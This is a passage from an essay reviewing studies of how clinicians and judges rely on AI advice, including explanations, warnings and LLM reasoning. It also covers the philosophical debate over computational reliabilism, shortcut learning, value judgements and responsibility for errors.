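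*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) was an early trial of whether explanations reduce this problem. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half the participants saw image-based explanations along with the AI's predictions.

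With a standard model and explanations, the clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. With a systematically biased model, it was 11.3 points lower, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

Few other studies of medical images have tested this directly. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and found only six that explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose. Two of the six found that explanations made decisions safer, two found that explanations made decisions less safe, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the two studies that found decisions were less safe, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that were deliberately misclassified.

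By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence found that explanations increased it. A developer who tests only whether doctors like an explanation, or tests it only with correct advice, may therefore miss the danger. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only with correct advice and acknowledges this limitation.

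### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its advice in ordinary sentences, which might be easier for a doctor to check than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups received advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

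- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five likeliest diagnoses, with a short reason for each;
- a step-by-step account of the reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who received no advice and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis. Neither of the other advice formats was significantly better than no advice.

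Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their data on wrong advice do not clearly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. With the list, they followed the wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. More generally, they followed the diagnosis about as often whether or not the explanation was correct.

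The step-by-step format may have done better partly because its advice was better. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, a difference of one case in 20. That case could account for up to five points of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained significant in an analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct. But it disappeared in an analysis limited to cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That analysis left out the cases where the format could have made the most difference.

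An AI system can also support an answer by citing sources, which is closer to justifying the answer than to explaining it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that searches clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, saw the system's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

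| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had good reason to give more weight to AI answers with supportive sources. When a physician and the AI disagreed and one was right, it was the AI in 121 of 144 cases with a supportive source and in 50 of 75 without one. But physicians gave up most of their correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, and they rejected most of the AI's correct advice when it had no such support.

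These figures do not prove that the sources changed the physicians' minds. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The finding about wrong advice is also based on only 48 cases.

A study of rare blood diseases suggests that a model's written reasoning may not help doctors once its answer has misled them. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response from the model, and that showing them its chain of thought did not reduce this effect. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 7 to 6,921.

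Advice from a language model could also make doctors less impartial, for example by changing their decisions more for some patients than for others. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this by showing 50 physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. After the physicians got advice from GPT-4, their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, so the gap between the two groups barely changed. The study used only one case, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

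### Warnings, stated certainty and the order of advice

Telling people how often a system is wrong is a simple alternative to explaining each output. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with 175 university students, who classified invented tissue samples with the help of a simulated AI. The AI was always wrong about one type of sample. Some students read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure.

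| | "20% wrong" | "80% correct" | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the misclassified samples, with AI | 13% | 20% | 29% |
| Errors on the same type of sample, after the AI was switched off | 7% | 13% | 19% |

The first group differed most clearly from the students who received no figure, but only in the later part of the AI-assisted phase. The two wordings of the figure did not differ significantly. In a further experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also gave some protection, but people who were warned and used the biased AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

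Jackson and colleagues found only a few studies of other remedies. In one, telling clinicians how certain the AI was improved their diagnoses overall, but they performed worse when the reported certainty was high. In another, experts benefited from explanations of low-certainty advice, but non-experts did not. In one study, giving clinicians figures on the AI's performance increased their trust in it, which is useful only if they trusted it too little before.

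Some designers ask professionals to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that the advice cannot shape their first impression. The evidence that this helps is weak. The one study in Jackson's review that compared the two orders found better performance when the AI's advice came first. The dermatologists in Küper's study all gave their own judgement first, and most kept it even when it was wrong.

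The two imaging studies that found safety benefits used explanations designed to make clinicians think again. According to Ud Din and colleagues, one used "frictional AI", which makes advice harder to accept without thought, and the other presented contrasting explanations, as a court hears both sides. This approach seems more promising than adding detail. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy.

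Professionals can also fail to learn from experience when to ignore a system, even when they see the result of every decision. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

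The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, so acting on the labels would make them appear correct. On a scale from 0 to 100, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. To discover the mistake, they would have had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

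### How well do the experiments reflect real work?

Most of these studies are small and artificial. The imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had a median of ten clinicians. The reviewers rated 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to every study with fewer than ten clinicians. They counted 23 of 34 studies as evidence that explanations improve decisions, but one of these is the study of neurosurgeons, in which nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions.

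Of the 45 studies in Jackson's review, only two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used a simulated AI. Many simulated systems are wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and their errors may not resemble those of a real model. In Choudhury's experiment, for instance, the AI was wrong more often than it was right. GPT-4, which Spitzer and Goh used, is also far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for doctors to notice.

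Time pressure could also change the results. In one experiment in Jackson's review, time limits made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone. With AI advice, they relied on it enough to match colleagues who had no time limit. This reliance helps when the advice is good, but busy clinicians may also check the advice less.

Researchers also seldom measure what happens to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 26 that concerned treatment decisions, only four used patients' clinical outcomes to judge whether the collaboration worked. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-reports.

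The few studies of real practice suggest that advice may have less effect there than in the laboratory. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial that gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with heatmaps while they were treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Jackson and colleagues report that in two other deployments, clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change.

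Field experiments are rarer outside medicine. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which a judge received pretrial risk scores for some arrested people but not for others. The scores come from a published points table that uses nine factors, such as age and earlier convictions, so the judge could work out how each score was calculated. The scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions. Because the trial compared explainable scores with no scores, it does not show whether the judge would have relied more or less on a score that nobody could explain.

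## When is a professional justified in relying on advice that cannot be explained?

Experiments can show whether judges and doctors rely on advice that nobody can explain, but not whether they are justified in doing so. Most of the debate about justification concerns medicine. One influential answer, the reliability view, is that a doctor may rely on such advice if there is good evidence that the system producing it is usually right.

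### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Defenders of the reliability view think doctors can treat AI in the same way. Their argument has four steps:

1. Medical knowledge is incomplete, so doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works.
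2. They are still right to use a treatment if careful tests show that it works.
3. Hospitals can test an AI system too, by comparing its outputs with what turns out to be true.
4. Doctors may therefore use an accurate system without being able to explain its outputs, and patients will suffer if doctors prefer a less accurate system because it is easier to explain.

The first step is hard to dispute, and medical history supports the second. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they had a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers had reasons to expect them to work.

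The third step is weaker. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, while many tests of AI measure only whether its outputs match old records. An accurate output does not help a patient if the doctor misreads it, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand might do more good. A model's accuracy can also depend on the local scanners and record-keeping, whereas a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital.

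Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the operator has to know how the machines can fail. They also think that doctors should want to know why their treatments work, even if doctors now accept some without knowing. These are good reasons for better tests and training, but they do not show that a doctor needs an explanation of every output.

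### Computational reliabilism

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends the reliability view using process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can be justified in believing what they see without knowing how the eye works. *Computational reliabilism* extends this theory to beliefs based on computer output. If a system for calculating chemotherapy doses usually gets them right, hospital staff are justified in believing that the next dose is right.

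They also need reasons to think that the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four sources of such reasons from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare a system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the way someone built the model;
- the system's history of successes and failures;
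- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace this evidence. The software that explains an opaque model is often opaque too, so a doctor would need a further reason to trust the explanation. This is a good argument against relying on an untested heatmap, but it does not apply to a scorecard that a nurse can add up by hand. Someone who accepts well-tested diagnoses should also accept well-tested explanations. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent about transparency. They say in their abstract that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

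Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, make two corrections to the theory. First, reliability depends on the user as well as the system. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more careful. Second, the required reliability rises with the stakes. Accuracy of 90% might be enough to decide which scan a radiologist reads first, but not whether to operate.

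### Explanations of a single case

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that existing explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, on data from both the developers' own setting and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use. According to Cinà and colleagues, the main problem is that users often cannot tell whether an explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. Boris Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, similarly criticise post-hoc explanations for producing "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better.

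Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody can be sure that the model recognised a kidney. But body mass index and blood glucose have clear meanings, so a doctor can judge whether it makes sense for a model to rely on them. A doctor might also notice that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. Cinà and colleagues add that a hospital can ask for both validation and explanation. This is reasonable, but experiments have not shown that explanations consistently help clinicians reject bad advice, so the case for requiring validation is stronger.

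### A system that is right 90% of the time

The most common objection to the reliability view is that average accuracy gives little information about an individual patient. Suppose a system diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Of every 1,000 patients, 800 stand for the X-ray and 200 are too ill to leave their beds.

| Correct diagnoses | 800 standing patients | 200 patients in bed | All 1,000 |
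|---|---|---|---|
| System | 760 (95%) | 140 (70%) | 900 (90%) |
| Doctor | 640 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

A doctor who knows only the overall figures should follow the system for everyone, which avoids 100 errors. Her evidence justifies this even for a patient in bed, although she would diagnose those patients more accurately on her own. Once she knows the subgroup figure, she should follow the system for standing patients and use her own judgement for the others, which gives 920 correct diagnoses.

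The example also shows a gap in reliabilism. When the system assesses a patient in bed, the process behind the output could be described as "the system", which is 90% reliable, or "the system used on a patient in bed", which is 70% reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A practical answer is to use the narrowest relevant group for which there are enough data. If a hospital checked only 50 patients in bed and the system was right about 35, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 81%, so the hospital could not rule out that the system was as good as the doctor. With 140 right out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

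Even for patients in bed, the doctor should not ignore the system. Suppose her errors are independent of the system's. If she and the system agree about a patient in bed, she can be 90% confident in the diagnosis. If they disagree, she is right only 63% of the time and has a good reason to order another test. They would disagree about 76 of the 200 patients. If the extra test were always right, ordering it for those 76 would raise correct diagnoses among the 200 from 160 to 188. The gain would be smaller in practice, because an X-ray that is hard for the doctor to read may also be hard for the system.

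A person and an AI show *complementarity* when they do better together than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats this as one sign of reliability among others. A hospital could therefore measure how well its doctors do with the system, as well as the system's accuracy on its own.

A faithful explanation could improve matters further. Suppose explanations show that, for 80 of the 200 patients in bed, the output depended on the patient's position rather than anything in the lungs. The system was right for 32 of these 80 patients and for 108 of the other 120. The doctor can now follow the system for the 120 and use her own judgement for the 80, of which she gets 64 right.

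| What the doctor knows | What she should do | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | follow the system for everyone | 900 |
| Accuracy by subgroup | use her own judgement for patients in bed | 920 |
| Accuracy by subgroup, and a faithful explanation of each output | use her own judgement only where position decided the output | 932 |

The last gain depends on someone having measured how often each kind of output is right. If the doctor had no subgroup figures, an explanation that included the patient's position might be her first warning of a problem. But if the explanation were a shadow on the left lung, she still would not know how often the system reads such shadows correctly.

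### Accuracy through shortcuts

Models do take shortcuts of this kind. CLP, a trade magazine, describes University of Washington research on several models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The models relied on things like text markers and the patient's position rather than clinically significant signs. Testing such a model at another hospital, where the markers differ, may expose the problem.

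Some shortcuts are harder to catch. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted by the University of Michigan, describes a hypothetical dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn that being female lowers the risk. If the hospital that tests the model has also underdiagnosed women, the model will look accurate when compared with the hospital's records.

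In a case described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, but concluding that they could safely go home would have been dangerous. Supporters of the reliability view reply that a hospital should use a model only for the task it has been tested on, just as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions. That would prevent the mistake if someone realised, for example by inspecting the model, that predicting deaths under current care and deciding who needs care are different tasks.

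Durán (2025) accepts in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that high accuracy is not enough. He discusses a neural network that supposedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy. It used no concept or theory of criminality, and he argues that its accuracy was the wrong kind of evidence for its reliability. This concession makes reliabilism more plausible, but it also means somebody must examine how developers built a system, and perhaps what it responds to, before a doctor can trust its record.

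### Rare errors and changed conditions

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different problem for reliabilism. Suppose a facial recognition system with an excellent record wrongly places an innocent person at a crime scene. One error hardly changes the system's accuracy, but Humphreys thinks it may be serious enough that people should stop regarding the system as reliable.

Durán answers that the first step after an error is to run the system again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck. But few errors can be excused this way, because a deterministic model makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input. Any mistake that comes from what such a model has learned will therefore count as systematic.

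Durán would deal with systematic errors by making judgements of reliability conditional on the circumstances in which a system is used. A facial recognition system may be reliable for uncovered faces but not for people wearing surgical masks, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Durán and Jongsma note that the cancer treatment adviser Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at two hospitals, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A professional therefore needs to know the conditions under which the system was tested and whether they still hold.

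Sometimes advice is wrong because of a problem in one person's data. NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' use of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. A doctor could have discovered this from a list of the prescriptions behind the score, without an explanation of how the model weighted them.

### Value judgements in the output

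Even reliable advice may not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that detects an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first.

Suppose p is the probability of infection, M the harm of leaving an infection untreated for now, and H the harm of giving antibiotics unnecessarily. Treating at once does less expected harm than waiting if

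p × M > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + M)

If leaving an infected baby untreated is nine times as harmful as giving antibiotics to an uninfected one, doctors should treat when the risk of infection is above 10%. If it is only four times as harmful, they should wait until the risk is above 20%. A baby with a 15% risk would get antibiotics under the first assumption but not under the second. A system that returns "15%" lets the doctor and parents decide how to weigh the two harms, whereas one that returns only "treat" has a weighting built in, perhaps without their noticing.

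A system that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients live may suit one patient but not another who mainly wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma argue that the problem is a lack of choice, not opacity, and that the system should present several suitable treatments with their risks. This would help, but patients and doctors would also need to know what the ranking measures. That requires some transparency about the system's purpose, though not an account of its internal calculations.

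### Giving reasons to a patient or a court

Durán and Jongsma think a doctor who recommends surgery on an algorithm's advice must be able to explain what the diagnosis means and what each treatment involves, but need not explain how the algorithm works. She could say, "This system has been right for 95 out of 100 patients like you, and the operation has these risks." This justifies relying on the system without explaining its output. That may be enough for a patient choosing a treatment, but not for one who suspects that the system made a mistake in her case.

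*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* sets a higher standard by recommending that physicians be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so they can evaluate it better. It also points out that possible liability affects physicians' behavior.

Courts can also accept evidence of reliability. As Durán describes it, Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony in US federal courts, calls for a reliable scientific basis and known error rates. But the published evidence may be weaker than it looks. IEEE notes that courts have often admitted DNA analysis software based on peer-reviewed articles in which only developers or crime laboratories reported results. Peer reviewers do not exhaustively test the software or look for flaws that could affect a particular defendant. An expert who relies on such articles can state an error rate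 but may be unable to say whether the software made an error in the defendant's case.

### What evidence should a professional ask for?

Different kinds of evidence answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on local patients | using the system in this hospital | which patients it fails |
| Results by subgroup | following or overriding it for patients like this one | groups that nobody checked |
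| Stated uncertainty | extra checks in doubtful cases | outputs that are confident but wrong |
| A proved explanation | a claim about which inputs fixed the output | whether the output is medically correct |
| An audit trail | finding out afterwards what went wrong | whether to follow the advice now |

The first two do the most to justify following advice. Explanations do not make up for missing validation. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) discusses a model that predicts a bowel complication after bladder removal. It comes with SHAP explanations for each patient, but its developers used records from a single centre and did not test it elsewhere. A surgeon at another hospital would therefore have little reason to believe its predictions, even with an explanation for each one.

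Stated uncertainty is useful only if it is accurate for the relevant patients. If the pneumonia system reported 90% confidence in every diagnosis, that figure would be correct on average but far too high for patients in bed. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians at a Danish online clinic welcomed charts of the model's confidence and uncertainty. They were willing to rely on the model for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview, and wanted ongoing data on its performance.

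Language models also may not always give the same advice on the same facts. Stan and colleagues describe a study in which models received descriptions of thyroid scans in either words or numbers, and often gave inconsistent answers.

An audit trail should record at least the input, output and model version. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability as being able to trace every decision to a specific model version. Without that record, a hospital may be unable to reproduce an earlier error after updating its system.

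Few doctors could collect all this evidence themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers to test systems together with their users. Developers would have to give the certifiers a list of the main design choices, the problems they expect and the measures they have taken. Most doctors could then rely on a system without understanding how it works, but only because someone else had examined its workings. IEEE also recommends independent benchmarks, and considers it worrying when only people with an interest in a system's success test it.

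### Who answers for an error?

Some critics fear a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for an opaque system's mistakes. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still responsible for how they use them. The comparison is limited, because an MRI scanner produces an image that a radiologist interprets, whereas a diagnostic system may also do the interpreting, which leaves the doctor with less to check.

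*Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that responsibility includes preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards. Doctors should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good enough, and should notice if their own skills are declining, but they do not have to become programmers.

In the pneumonia example, responsibility for misdiagnosing a patient in bed depends on who knew, or should have known, about the 70% figure.

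- If the doctor knew and followed the system without a good reason, much of the responsibility is hers.
- If the hospital or the developer knew and did not tell her, she acted reasonably on the evidence she had, and they are mainly to blame.
- If nobody had checked, the blame lies mostly with those who should have tested the system before putting it into use.

A doctor who overrides the system with good reason for a patient in bed may also turn out to be wrong. Her decision is still justified, because she would be wrong about 20% of patients in bed and the system would be wrong about 30%.

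This division of responsibility assumes that the doctor has the time and authority to disagree. If a hospital expects her to approve 100 outputs an hour, it has in effect let the system decide, and should be responsible for the results. In a review, Blackman is persuaded by the case against opaque medical systems that act autonomously, but not by the case against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

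IEEE wants organisations to map roles and responsibilities so that each important decision can be traced to a named person. It notes that no one is currently held accountable if a wrong risk score keeps someone in jail too long.
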